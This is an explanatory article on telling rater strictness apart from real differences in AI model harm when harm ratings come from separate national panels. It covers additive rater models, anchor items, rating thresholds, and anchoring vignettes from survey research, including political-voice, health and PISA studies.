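# Telling Rater Strictness Apart from Model Harm in Cross-Cultural Ratings

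## Why a gap in harm ratings has two possible causes

Harm ratings are scores that people give to an AI system's outputs according to how harmful they are. Developers use the scores to compare models and to train them. Many now collect them on an ordered scale with several steps because, as *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) argues, a choice between safe and unsafe loses too much detail. Raters have to understand an output to judge it, so a system that works in many languages tends to have separate raters for each language, who see only the outputs in that language. If the average score is higher in one country than in another, the gap could come from the outputs or from the raters, since both differ between the countries.

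Suppose a developer tests one chatbot in two countries on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4 (extremely harmful). Raters in each country score the chatbot's outputs in their own language. The mean score is 2.0 in country A and 2.8 in country B. Is the chatbot more harmful in country B?

The simplest useful model treats each score as a sum:

score = harm level + rater strictness + noise

The harm level is how harmful an output is to the people it reaches, which is what a safety comparison is meant to measure. Rater strictness is a rater's tendency to give the same output a higher harm score than another rater does. (Much of the literature calls this "rater severity", which is easy to confuse with the severity of the harm.) Noise is variation from one judgement to the next that doesn't consistently raise or lower scores. The statistician R. A. Fisher fitted a model of this form to crop trials,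 and *Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2015) adapted it to panels that assess research and grant proposals.

With enough scores the noise averages out, and the two country means leave a single equation, in which each gap is country B minus country A:

0.8 = harm gap + strictness gap

Suppose the mean harm rating is 0.8 higher in country B than in country A. If the two groups of raters are equally strict, the chatbot is 0.8 more harmful in country B. The gap would be the same if the chatbot were equally harmful in both countries and country B's raters were 0.8 stricter. It would also be the same if the chatbot were 0.3 less harmful in country B and the raters there were 1.1 stricter, in which case the raw means would wrongly suggest that the chatbot is more harmful in country B.

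Hiring more raters or collecting more outputs does not separate harm from strictness, because every score from country B is the sum of the harm level and the strictness there. A bigger study would estimate the 0.8 gap more precisely but would not show how much of it comes from harm and how much from strictness. MacKay and colleagues describe the general problem, which is that adding any constant to all the true values and subtracting it from all the assessors' biases leaves the fit unchanged. Within one connected panel this is harmless, because the constant only sets where zero lies. When a panel splits into two halves with no assessor and no item in common, the analyst can choose a different constant for each half, so the distance between the halves is arbitrary.

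Statistical software can hide this ambiguity. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a help page for the rating-analysis program Facets, warns that with disconnected data the program prints one of infinitely many equally likely solutions, while the standard errors and fit statistics look normal. In an example on a companion page, *Subset reconnection*, separate pairs of judges rate separate groups of scientists. One scientist, Betty, gets the highest score, but she may be the most able or may have had the most lenient judges.

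An analyst can always get an answer by making an assumption. Assuming that the raters are equally strict attributes the whole 0.8 gap to harm, while assuming that the outputs are equally harmful attributes it all to strictness. Some panels adjust each assessor's scores so that everyone has the same average. This assumes that every assessor received equally good material, and MacKay and colleagues reject the adjustment for that reason. Random assignment would justify the assumption, but raters receive outputs by language, which is what the developer wants to compare.

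There is evidence against both assumptions. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, had 23 language models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages, extracted the associations that the models made between social groups and traits, and had one pool of 247 people in the UK judge how harmful each association was. With one pool for all ten languages, differences between languages could not come from differently strict national panels. Roughly half of the harmful associations that a model produced turned up in at most two of the languages. The total number per language varied only modestly, so the outputs differed more in kind than in amount, but nobody could have known that in advance. (The price of the single pool is that British raters set the standard for stories in Hindi and Arabic.)

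Raters can differ in strictness. In *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), four people with experience of disability rated the harmfulness of the same 175 prompts from 1 to 5. Their median scores ranged from 2 to 4, although they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. Since the prompts were the same, the two-point spread came from the raters. Averaging over a large group would smooth out individual differences like these, but it would not remove a tendency that most of the group shares.

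### Nested and crossed designs

Whether a study can separate harm from strictness depends on which raters score which outputs. The grid below shows the developer's study, cut down to two raters and two outputs per country, with one extra row.

| | Rater A1 | Rater A2 | Rater B1 | Rater B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1, language A | score | score | | |
| Output 2, language A | score | score | | |
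| Output 3, language B | | | score | score |
| Output 4, language B | | | score | score |
| Shared output | score | score | score | score |

Without the last row, this is a nested design, in which each rater group judges only its own items. The human check in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, a multilingual safety study from October 2026, is an extreme case because a single native-speaking graduate student per language applies a five-point scale. The scores therefore can't separate that student's quirks from the effects of the language.

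In a crossed design, every rater group judges the same items. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate all 150 prompts, which lets them compare any two people on identical material. Crossing is harder when raters read different languages, because it requires translation or bilingual raters. A study that used only translated items would also miss what the chatbot writes to people in each country.

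Shared outputs can help separate the two causes. Suppose the developer keeps the two separate sets and adds some outputs that both groups score, and country B's raters score these 0.6 higher on average. If the shared outputs are equally harmful in both countries, the 0.6 is due to strictness alone. Subtracting it from the 0.8 gap between the separate sets leaves a harm gap of 0.2, so most of the apparent difference between the countries came from the raters.

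An item used this way is called an anchor item. An anchoring vignette is an anchor item written for this purpose, usually a short description of a made-up case. Anchor equivalence is the assumption that an anchor item has the same harm level for every group. The subtraction also requires raters to be as strict with the shared outputs as with their own country's. A bridge rater, a bilingual person who scores both countries' outputs, can also connect the two blocks. Linking means using shared items or shared raters to put separate groups' scores on one scale. The connection can be indirect, as when A shares some items with a third group that shares other items with B.

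MacKay and colleagues simulated 15 assessors scoring 3,000 items, each out of 100, with assessor biases of typically 15 points. With two assessors per item, plain averages missed the true values by about ten points, and reducing the error to six points took more than six assessors per item. Fisher's correction, which uses the items that assessors have in common, reduced the error to six points with only two or three assessors per item. The simulated scores were generated from the additive model, so errors will be somewhat larger with real raters.

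Missing overlap can also mislead analysts who use more elaborate statistics. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) fitted a model with terms for rater, item and noise to eight safety datasets. They then added a term for each rater's cultural zone, a grouping of countries by their answers to the World Values Survey. Zone accounted for about 18% of the variation between raters in CulturalFrames, a dataset of AI-generated images, and less than 8% in each of the others. But CulturalFrames is nested, meaning that raters from each culture judged a separate set of images. Unless those sets are equally bad on average, the zone term includes differences between the images as well as between the raters, so the 18% is not reliable evidence that culture matters more in that dataset. Saakyan and colleagues exclude CulturalFrames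 when they compare cultural groups item by item.

### Thresholds

So far we have treated strictness as a single number added to a score. Raters actually choose a category, so it helps to look at how they choose.

*The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an expert rating a country on a matter such as freedom from political killings perceives a level on a continuous underlying scale, with some error, and reports the category that level falls into. A threshold is the point where a rater moves from one category to the next, so rater *r* picks category *k* when the perceived level is above τ(*r*, *k*−1) and at or below τ(*r*, *k*). Each rater has their own thresholds, which no wording of the categories can fix completely: "Mary's 'somewhat' may be Bob's 'mostly.'" Agreement can also mislead, since five experts who all tick "mostly respected" may have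 quite different conditions in mind.

A harm scale from 0 to 4 has four thresholds, the points where a rating moves up a category. Suppose a typical rater in country A has thresholds at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 on the underlying scale, and a typical rater in country B has each threshold 0.6 lower, at −0.1, 0.9, 1.9 and 2.9. An output at 2.0 on the underlying scale gets a 2 in country A and a 3 in country B, while an output at 1.7 gets a 2 in both. The 0.6 difference in strictness therefore appears as a full point on some outputs and as no difference on others, and the rating gap is close to 0.6 only when averaged over many outputs.

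This is a shift, where every threshold moves by the same amount. The distances between thresholds can also stretch or shrink. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) uses a model that multiplies the common thresholds by one number specific to each examiner and then shifts them by another. Halving the distances between country A's thresholds while keeping the middle of the scale in place gives thresholds of 1.25, 1.75, 2.25 and 2.75. A rater with these thresholds gives a 0 to an output at 1.0, which country A would score 1, and a 4 to an output at 3.0, which country A would score 3. That rater is more lenient than country A on mild outputs and stricter on bad ones. Over a balanced set of anchor items these differences could cancel, and the developer would find a strictness gap of zero even though the rater uses the scale differently from country A.

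The thresholds can also move unevenly. A rater who gives a 4 only to catastrophes may have one unusual threshold and three ordinary ones. Some of this unevenness comes from response style, a habit of using a scale the same way whatever the question, such as choosing the ends or staying in the middle.

Kaplan and Zhao (2025), in *Comparing latent inequality with ordinal data*, point out that without some restriction on how two groups' thresholds differ, nobody can tell a difference in the underlying quantity from a difference in thresholds. Knowing only the direction of the threshold difference can still help. If country B's raters need at least as much harm as country A's before moving up to each category, and still give higher scores, their result implies that the outputs in country B are more harmful over part of the range. The worrying case is when country B's raters need less harm, because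 their higher scores could then come from lower thresholds alone.

A simple shift is good enough more often for some groups than for others. Kaplan and Zhao cite earlier work by Lindeboom and van Doorslaer that compared people's ratings of their own health with a more objective index. Groups that differed in language, income or education mostly used the same thresholds, and when their thresholds did differ, it was nearly always by a simple shift. Some thresholds moved unevenly between age groups and between the sexes.

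### What "the raters differ" can mean

If the shared outputs do score 0.6 higher in country B, the statement that the raters differ could describe any of three situations.

The same output may do more harm in one country than in another. For example, a false statement about polling hours does more harm in a country that votes next week than in one that voted last month. If raters in the country about to vote score it higher, their ratings reflect a real difference in harm, and anchor equivalence has failed.

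A gap can also appear when the damage is the same but people in one place judge it more severely. Saakyan and colleagues list an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church that none of the eight raters from countries with more secular values marked as harmful, while all five from countries with more traditional values did. Both groups came from countries that put weight on self-expression. The gap seems to reflect a difference in values, but the comment may also hurt more people, or hurt them more deeply, where the Church matters more. Thirteen ratings are too few to tell which.

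In the remaining case, people feel the same about the same damage, but some give it a higher number. This also happens in tasks that have nothing to do with values. *The Relationships Between Common Measurements of Taste Function* describes an experiment in which people rated the bitterness of a test chemical and the heaviness of six identical-looking jars. Those who rated the chemical as more bitter also tended to rate the jars as heavier (a correlation of 0.46). The two sensations should be unrelated, so the likely explanation is that some people use bigger numbers.

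Mishra and colleagues' model of safety ratings can represent most of this. It assigns each item a true severity (the harm level). One function maps that severity to how a particular rater perceives it, which accounts for differences in judgement. Another maps the perception to the rater's score, which accounts for differences in reporting. Because the model gives each item only one true severity, it would need a separate value for each country to represent an output that does more damage in one country than in another.

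The difference in reporting is plainly a measurement issue. If two people hold the same view and one writes 2 where the other writes 3, nothing is lost by correcting for it. Whether the difference in judgement is also a measurement issue is disputed. Survey researchers speak of differential item functioning (DIF) when people from different groups give different answers to the same thing at the same underlying level. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* gives the example of older women, who tend to apply a slightly more optimistic benchmark to their own health. Whether DIF covers a difference in judgement about harm depends on how the underlying level of harm is defined. If it is the damage done, a more severe judgement of equal damage counts as DIF and an analyst should remove it. If it is harm as the people concerned see it, the more severe judgement is part of what the developer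 set out to measure.

Researchers who study rater disagreement have moved towards keeping such differences. Xu and Jurgens's (2026) survey, *Beyond Consensus*, describes a shift from treating disagreement as noise to treating it as a signal of perspective. Li and colleagues take this view in PluriHarms, and it is persuasive for some harms, because whether a remark humiliates someone depends partly on how that person takes it. The argument for a common standard is that people who have put up with bad treatment for years may get used to it and give it low harm ratings. A developer who took those ratings at face value would then judge the chatbot safest where people are most used to bad treatment.

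Not every disagreement reflects a difference in values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) traces disagreement among safety raters to misunderstood tasks and unclear policies as well as to groups with different priorities, and no one proposes preserving the disagreement that comes from misunderstandings. Even a change in one person's ratings can be hard to interpret. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* describes a person who rated a chronic pain at 7 out of 10, had a kidney stone, and then rated the same chronic pain at 5. The US National Research Council, the source of the example, treats this as a recalibration of the person's scale. One could also say that the person, now knowing what severe pain is like, sincerely judges the chronic pain to be less bad.

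The developer's estimate of the harm gap depends on what explains the 0.6 rating gap on the shared outputs. If it comes entirely from differences in reporting, the harm gap is 0.2. If it comes entirely from differences in judgement, the harm gap is 0.2 by a common standard and 0.8 by the standards of each country's own public. If the shared outputs do 0.4 more damage in country B, only 0.2 of the 0.6 comes from strictness, and the harm gap is 0.6.

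## Political voice in China and Mexico: anchoring vignettes

In surveys completed in June 2002 for the World Health Organization (WHO), people in China and Mexico rated how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them, on a five-point scale from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexican respondents. Yet Mexicans had recently voted out the ruling party, the PRI, in an election that observers widely judged free and fair, and nothing comparable had happened in China. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) used this case to introduce anchoring vignettes in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*.

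A survey of self-ratings is an extreme nested design, because each person rates only one item, their own situation, and nobody else rates it. A Chinese respondent who answers "some say" may have real influence or may require very little influence to call it "some".

King and colleagues therefore added five items that everybody could judge, each describing a person who lacks clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the problem and looks likely to win. Imelda is collecting signatures for a petition to the political parties. Jane thinks a vote for the opposition would be futile because the government is certain to win. Toshiro's local leaders could help, but they put industrial development first. Moses can't vote, believes that nobody in government cares, and does nothing. Respondents rated these people on the same five-point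 scale they used for themselves. Moses has the same say in government whoever reads about him, so if Chinese respondents rate his say higher than Mexican respondents do, the difference should come from how they use the scale.

The samples were small, with 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. They were pretests for later national surveys, so the comparison covers only those provinces.

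### Recoding each answer against the vignettes

King and colleagues offer two ways to use the vignette ratings. The simpler one is non-parametric, meaning that it assumes no particular statistical distribution. It ignores which category a person chose for themselves and keeps only where that choice falls among the same person's vignette ratings. Let y be the self-rating and z₁ < z₂ < … < z_J the ratings of J vignettes, from least say to most. The recoded answer C is:

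- C = 1 if y < z₁
- C = 2 if y = z₁
- C = 3 if z₁ < y < z₂
- and so on, up to C = 2J + 1 if y > z_J

A respondent can be level with any of the J vignettes or in any of the J + 1 spaces below, between and above them, which makes 2J + 1 positions. Three vignettes give seven positions. The table applies the rule to three invented respondents, with answers coded from 1 (no say) to 5 (unlimited say).

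| | Moses | Jane | Alison | Self | Position C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Respondent 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Respondent 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2, 3 or 4 |

Respondents 1 and 2 both rate themselves 3, but the recoding puts respondent 2 higher because respondent 1 feels less influential than Jane and respondent 2 feels more influential than her.

Respondent 3 gives Moses, Jane and themselves the same rating. Matching Moses means position 2 and matching Jane means position 4, so C can only be narrowed to the range from 2 to 4. If respondent 3 had rated themselves 3, the tie between Moses and Jane would not have mattered, because a rating above both of theirs and below Alison's means position 5. King and colleagues treat a misordering, such as giving Moses more say than Jane, as a tie between the two. In the slides *Anchoring Vignettes for Interpersonally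 Incomparable Survey Responses*, King (2007) gives a rough rule for such cases, which he calls wrong but simple, of dividing the respondent equally among the possible positions.

Ties are hard to avoid on a short scale. Five vignettes in principle give 11 possible positions for a self-rating, but a respondent who rates all five differently on a five-point scale has to use every category, so the self-rating must tie with one of the vignettes.

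After recoding, the order of the countries reversed, and the Mexicans had more say than the Chinese. About 40% of the Chinese respondents placed themselves below Moses.

### Estimating the thresholds

The second method is a statistical model. It starts from the ordered probit, a standard regression for ordered answers, which assumes that everyone has the same thresholds. King and colleagues let the thresholds differ between people and use the vignettes to estimate them. For one self-rating question, respondent i perceives their own level with some random error:

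Y*(i) ~ Normal(μ(i), 1), with μ(i) = β·X(i)

Here μ(i) is the person's actual level, and X(i) holds traits such as country, age, sex and education. The respondent's thresholds, τ(i, 1), τ(i, 2) and so on, turn the perceived level Y*(i) into an answer. They depend on traits too, which the model calls V(i):

τ(i, 1) = γ₁·V(i)

τ(i, k) = τ(i, k−1) + exp(γₖ·V(i)) for the higher thresholds

The exponential keeps each threshold above the one before it. If country appears in both X and V, the self-ratings alone give almost no basis for deciding whether it changes the level or the thresholds, which is the ambiguity of the harm gap again. The vignettes supply the missing information. Respondent i perceives vignette j as

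Z*(i, j) ~ Normal(θ(j), σ²)

and turns that perception into an answer with the same thresholds. The level θ(j) is the same for every respondent, so any consistent difference between countries in the vignette ratings has to go into the thresholds.

In an ordinary ordered probit that controlled for age, sex and education, estimated political voice was 0.67 higher for the Chinese than for the Mexicans (standard error 0.08), measured in standard deviations of the error in people's perceptions. In the same comparison with the vignettes, it was 0.36 lower for the Chinese (standard error 0.09).

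The thresholds explain the reversal. Entering a 40-year-old woman with eight years of schooling into the published coefficients gives roughly these values:

| Border between answers | Mexico | China |
|---|---|---|
| No say / little say | 0.55 | −0.51 |
| Little say / some say | 1.23 | 0.07 |
| Some say / a lot of say | 1.84 | 0.93 |
| A lot of say / unlimited say | 2.10 | 1.42 |

The model estimates the Mexican woman's actual level of political influence at about 0.51 and the Chinese woman's at 0.15. The Mexican woman is near the border between "no say" and "little say", while the Chinese woman, despite having less influence, is near the border between "little say" and "some say". Moses, at 0.62, has "little say" by the Mexican thresholds and "some say" by the Chinese ones. The gap between the two countries' thresholds is more than 1 at the bottom of the scale and about 0.7 at the top, so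 subtracting a single strictness figure from every Chinese answer would have been only roughly right.

The model also needs fewer vignette ratings than the recoding method, which requires them from every respondent. The model can estimate the thresholds from a random subset of respondents and apply them to the rest, but it assigns identical thresholds to people with the same recorded traits.

### What the correction assumes

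Both methods rely on two assumptions. One is response consistency, which means that people use the same thresholds to rate the vignettes as to rate themselves. It would fail if people who felt inferior to the characters demanded more of their own situation before calling it "a lot of say". The model applies this assumption by using the same γ coefficients for self-ratings and vignette ratings.

Vignette equivalence is anchor equivalence applied to vignettes. In the model, it means that θ(j) does not depend on i. It can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. When King and colleagues were developing health questions, they considered describing a healthy person as someone who can run 20 km. Some people they interviewed in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would consider running that far must be peculiar or mentally ill, and so less healthy than someone who could run only 5 km.

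A list of frequently asked questions about the method, *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), argues that a correction can help even when response consistency is imperfect. A self-rating contains the actual level A plus the person's reporting habit for self-ratings, DIFₛ. The vignettes reveal the habit for vignettes, DIFᵥ. Subtracting one from the other leaves

A + (DIFₛ − DIFᵥ)

which is closer to A than the raw rating as long as the two habits resemble each other. They normally should, since the same person answers both questions.

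That argument depends on the assumption of equivalence. If one group's reporting habits are consistent but its members see every vignette as δ higher than the other group does, the correction subtracts DIF + δ instead of DIF and misses the true level by δ. The corrected rating is closer to the true level than the raw rating only if δ is smaller in absolute value than the DIF. In the political survey, the corrected difference between the countries would vanish if the Chinese respondents saw all five characters as having 0.36 more say than the Mexicans did. A difference of about 1.03 in how they saw the characters would bring back the raw result.

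The available evidence doesn't rule out a difference in perceptions that large. King and colleagues point out that the estimated vignette levels came out in the intended order, from 1.28 for Alison down to 0.62 for Moses. But the model estimates one level per vignette for both countries together, so the order can't show that the two countries agreed. Alison's influence depends on an opposition candidate who is about to defeat the incumbent, a situation that a respondent in China may have had to imagine. There is also no physical measure of political influence to check the vignettes against. The strongest support for the corrected result is that it matches what anyone would expect from the two countries' politics.

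### Checks against measured health

King and colleagues tested the vignette correction on eyesight because it can be measured directly. Surveys in China (9,484 people) and Slovakia (1,183) asked how much difficulty people had in recognising someone across the road. A random half of the respondents also rated eight vignettes about other people's eyesight, and the other half took a standard eye-chart test. The chart score is the distance in metres at which a person with normal vision would see as well as the respondent does at six metres, so a higher score is worse. The average was 8.0 in Slovakia and 10.8 in China. In the ordered probit, there was practically no difference between the two countries' self-ratings (0.01, with a standard error of 0.05). After the vignette correction, estimated vision was worse in China by 0.46, the same direction as the chart scores. The probit and chart scales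 aren't comparable, so the check can't show whether the correction was the right size.

The success did not carry over to a larger comparison. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues, 2015) examined WHO surveys that included eye tests in six countries. Raw self-ratings of distance vision ranked China first, Mexico second and Ghana fifth, and vignette correction did not change the ranking. The eye tests put Ghana first and Mexico last.

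Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues also tested the assumptions directly, using 52,388 respondents in ten countries and five vignettes for each of eight areas of health. About a quarter of respondents rated the vignettes for any one area. The easiest check is whether people put the vignettes in the intended order. Even with ties counted as correct, the share who did ranged from 44% for sleep to 70% for mobility, and it was below 60% in half of the 80 combinations of country and health area.

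Agreement on the order is weak evidence anyway, because two groups can rank the vignettes identically and still disagree about how far apart they are. A stricter test, which Bago d'Uva and colleagues proposed in 2011, compares those distances. The analyst sets one vignette to zero for everybody and estimates where each group places the others:

perceived level of vignette j = α(j) + λ(j)·X(i) + noise

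If equivalence holds, country, education and the other traits in X don't affect how respondents perceive the vignettes, and every λ is zero. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues rejected this for all eight health areas. With samples of about 12,000 per area, even trivial violations would lead to rejection, but these were not trivial. In the reference group, the distance between the mildest and worst pain vignettes was 3.5 units in Ghana, 4.5 in Russia and only 1.3 in Mexico. A unit is the standard deviation of the noise in the ratings. In a similar unit, a shift of 0.36 would erase the difference between China and Mexico. The pain figures don't refute the political result, because the topics differ, but they do show that shifts of the necessary size occur.

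The Mexican figure may reflect a misunderstanding of the worst answer category, "Extreme/Cannot do". Some respondents may have taken "cannot do" to mean that they couldn't answer the question. Only 14% of Mexicans chose this category for the worst pain vignette, compared with 49% of respondents elsewhere. But many other countries differ too, and Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues suspect the content of the vignettes. One describes pain from using a computer too much, and four of the vision vignettes mention reading, which is a different benchmark in places where many people can't read.

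A few pairs of countries passed, including Ghana and South Africa for mobility, and France and the Netherlands for sleep. In the United States, 4,528 people rated similar vignettes three at a time, and between 71% and 91% put them in the right order, but the stricter test still rejected equivalence. Americans with a college degree saw the mildest pain vignette as about one unit further from the worst than those with no degree did, so people who share a language and a government can still interpret the vignettes differently.

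Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013), in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults*, reached a similar conclusion for people aged 50 and over at eight sites in Africa and Asia. On average, respondents at every site rated the five mobility vignettes in the intended order, but the stricter test rejected equivalence between sites. Within single sites, equivalence for mobility was not rejected in Ghana, Kenya, South Africa or India. The first three had between 105 and 213 respondents each, too few to detect much, so the result from India, with 1,307 respondents, is more convincing.

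The stricter test cannot detect when a group sees every vignette as worse by the same amount, because it fixes one vignette at zero in every group and measures only the distances between vignettes. Such a shift looks exactly like a uniform shift in thresholds. The test can therefore provide good evidence against equivalence but only much weaker evidence for it.

Testing response consistency requires an outside measure, because the analyst has to know people's actual health to work out what thresholds they use when rating themselves. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues used eye tests and timed walks. Thresholds derived from these had much the same spacing as thresholds derived from the vignettes, although the spacing clearly differed for vision in Russia. This comparison can't establish that the two sets of thresholds are at the same height. Hirve and colleagues ran a formal test, using walking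 speed and grip strength to measure mobility, and word recall and similar tasks to measure cognition. They rejected consistency at all three sites where they had the data. Their samples were small (293 people for mobility, only 40 of them in India), and the test assumes that the physical measures capture everything relevant about a person's health. Someone with a good grip and a painful hip would look inconsistent because the measures missed the pain.

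### Attempts to improve the vignettes

One approach is to choose vignettes more carefully, and King and Wand's *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* (2007) develops methods for evaluating and selecting them. A natural criterion is how well a set spreads respondents over the available positions, since a vignette that everyone places far above themselves adds little information. Hirve and colleagues tried smaller subsets of their health vignettes, but both assumptions still failed. A set of vignettes can separate respondents well even if people in two countries understand it differently.

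Researchers can also change the order of the questions. *Anchoring Vignettes* advised asking for the self-rating first, because reading the vignettes might influence it. Hopkins and King reversed this advice in *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* (2010). The influence is useful because reading the vignettes first helps respondents see what the question is about. Hopkins and King also tried having people compare themselves directly with the characters, but the answers were less consistent and less informative than separate ratings of self and characters.

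Other researchers have made the characters resemble the respondent in age and sex, which should encourage people to apply the standards they use for themselves. Grol-Prokopczyk (2014), in *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies*, found that this matching was sometimes ineffective. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* describes a tension between the two assumptions in connection with patients' quality of life. A detailed description helps equivalence because it leaves less room for different readings, but it can weaken response consistency because a more specific character may have little in common with the respondent.

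Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, replaced the text of vignettes with pictures, which they chose partly through a pretest with 201 people. They recruited 3,149 people in the United States from four groups: white, Black, Hispanic answering in English and Hispanic answering in Spanish. They randomly assigned participants to see either text or pictures, and used three vignettes for each of four health areas. The average time per vignette fell from 16–18 seconds with text to about 8 with pictures, and many more people recognised the intended order of the vignettes.

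| Share who ordered the vignettes as intended | Text | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Sleep | 17.7% | 74.0% |
| Mobility | 19.8% | 43.4% |
| Mood | 67.1% | 81.8% |

The pictures did not make the vignettes equivalent across groups, however. Spanish-speaking respondents saw the mildest pain vignette as closer to the worst one than white respondents did, by 0.82 units with text and 1.21 with pictures. The stricter test rejected equivalence in seven of the eight combinations. The text version for sleep passed because respondents hardly distinguished its middle vignette from its worst one, which left little for the groups to disagree about.

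Hu and colleagues nevertheless recommend correcting the ratings. After either kind of correction, a statistical model that treats the four self-ratings as signs of one underlying state of health fitted the data better. The better fit suggests less measurement error in the ratings overall, but it doesn't establish that the remaining differences between the groups are real, which a comparison of countries requires.

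### Applying vignettes to harm ratings

The surveys above asked about health and political influence, so they don't show how well vignettes would work for harm ratings. Raters would score a chatbot's outputs instead of themselves, and a few anchor texts instead of Alison and Moses. Suppose a rater in country A scores three anchors 0, 2 and 3 on the 0-to-4 scale, and gives one of country A's outputs a 2. A rater in country B scores the same anchors 1, 3 and 4, and gives one of country B's outputs a 3. Both outputs tie with the middle anchor, which puts them at position 4 of 7, so the one-point gap between them disappears.

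Response consistency should be easier to achieve here than in a health survey. Survey respondents know their own health firsthand but judge a stranger's from a few sentences, whereas raters judge other people's texts throughout. If the anchors look like ordinary outputs and appear at random among them, raters have little reason to treat them differently. A stiff translation or a two-line case summary could still stand out among full-length chatbot answers. King and colleagues also allow people to use the scale differently for different questions, each with its own vignettes. A rater who is strict about insults may well be relaxed about medical advice, so each type of harm would need its own anchors.

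Vignettes also add proportionally less work to rating tasks than to surveys. Five vignettes for one self-rating multiply the length of a questionnaire, but a rater who scores several hundred outputs would hardly notice a few extra. With several anchors per rater, an analyst could estimate each rater's thresholds directly instead of predicting them from age, sex and country. *Anchoring Vignettes* mentions this kind of extension and notes that it requires more than one vignette. It would matter for safety ratings because the panels are often small, so one unusual rater can move a country's average.

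Equivalence is harder to achieve. One of the WHO pain vignettes describes a monthly headache that goes away an hour after taking a pill. Such a headache hurts about as much in one country as in another, but respondents still disagreed about the pain vignettes. The harm a text does can depend on where people read it, as with the false statement about polling hours. A man whom a post reveals to be gay may be embarrassed in one country and imprisoned in another. Some insults have no equivalent in the target language, and a translator who substitutes a local one has written a different item. If raters score such anchors differently because the harm differs, the correction will treat the difference as strictness and subtract it from all their other scores.

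A developer could make the anchors more equivalent across countries by stating the consequences in them. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues praise a study of Irish students' drinking in which the vignettes stated how many drinks each character had in a night, which leaves little to interpretation. An anchor for harm could similarly say that a reader followed a chatbot's advice, took twice the safe dose of a medicine and spent two days in hospital. Raters in both countries would then judge the same damage. But raters have to guess the consequences of real outputs, and they may use the scale differently when they already know how a case ended. Stating the consequences could therefore improve equivalence but weaken response consistency, much as with the patients' quality of life.

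*Reporting heterogeneity in the associations between personality and health problems* warns that people who have had a health problem might rate a vignette about it differently from people who have not. Similarly, if harassment is common in country B, its raters may see more harm in an anchor about harassment than country A's raters do, or less harm if they have grown used to it. These two reactions would shift the correction in opposite directions.

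The stricter test would reveal some of these problems, because the rating of a post about someone's sexuality would probably move relative to the rating of an anchor about a wrong dose. But it would miss the case where country B's raters find every anchor 0.6 more harmful. A developer would need evidence from outside the ratings to detect that, such as what the local law punishes or what happened to people after similar texts appeared. This evidence is easiest to get for physical dangers. A pharmacologist can confirm that an overdose is equally dangerous in both countries, but no outside expert can do the same for an insult to a religion.

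## School surveys in PISA: correcting for response style

PISA, the OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment, tests 15-year-olds in mathematics, reading and science. Students also fill in a questionnaire about their attitudes and their teachers, so researchers can compare students' ratings with test scores that don't depend on how anyone uses a rating scale.

The table shows how mathematics scores in 2012 varied with three attitudes among 423,553 students in 53 countries and regions. Each figure is a standardised slope, which gives the change in mathematics score, in standard deviations, associated with a rise of one standard deviation in the attitude. The slopes are adjusted for sex, family background and national income.

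| Attitude to mathematics | Between students in a country | Between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.34 | −0.29 |
| Interest | 0.18 | −0.35 |
| Belief that it is useful | 0.14 | −0.42 |

Within a country, the keener students do better. But the countries with the keener students do worse.

Differences in scale use could explain this, if students in high-scoring countries give more modest answers. The pattern could also be real, because students in some countries may work hard at a subject they don't enjoy if they expect it to benefit them later. When researchers added an index of how much each society values perseverance and thrift, the between-country slope for confidence shrank from −0.29 to −0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. A negative slope between countries therefore doesn't prove that the ratings are wrong, and a correction could make the slope positive without making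 the ratings accurate.

### The 2012 vignettes

The OECD added anchoring vignettes to two of the three versions of the 2012 questionnaire. One set described three teachers' control of their classes. The first teacher has calm students and arrives on time. The second arrives early, but her students often interrupt. The third teacher's students also interrupt, and as a result he often arrives five minutes late. Students rated how strongly they agreed that each teacher was in control, on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A second set of three vignettes covered teachers' support for students.

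*Comparisons of Student Perceptions of Teacher's Performance in the Classroom* (Vonkova, Zamarro and colleagues, 2015) applied the statistical model from the political-voice study to answers from more than 310,000 students. In the raw answers, 30% of American students but only 17% of Dutch students strongly agreed that their mathematics teacher kept the class orderly. But Dutch students also rated the best of the imaginary teachers less favorably. Across all 68 countries and regions, the adjustment changed the relationship between classroom management and test scores from negative to positive. The adjusted country averages correlated at only 0.4 with the raw ones, so the adjustment changed much of the ranking.

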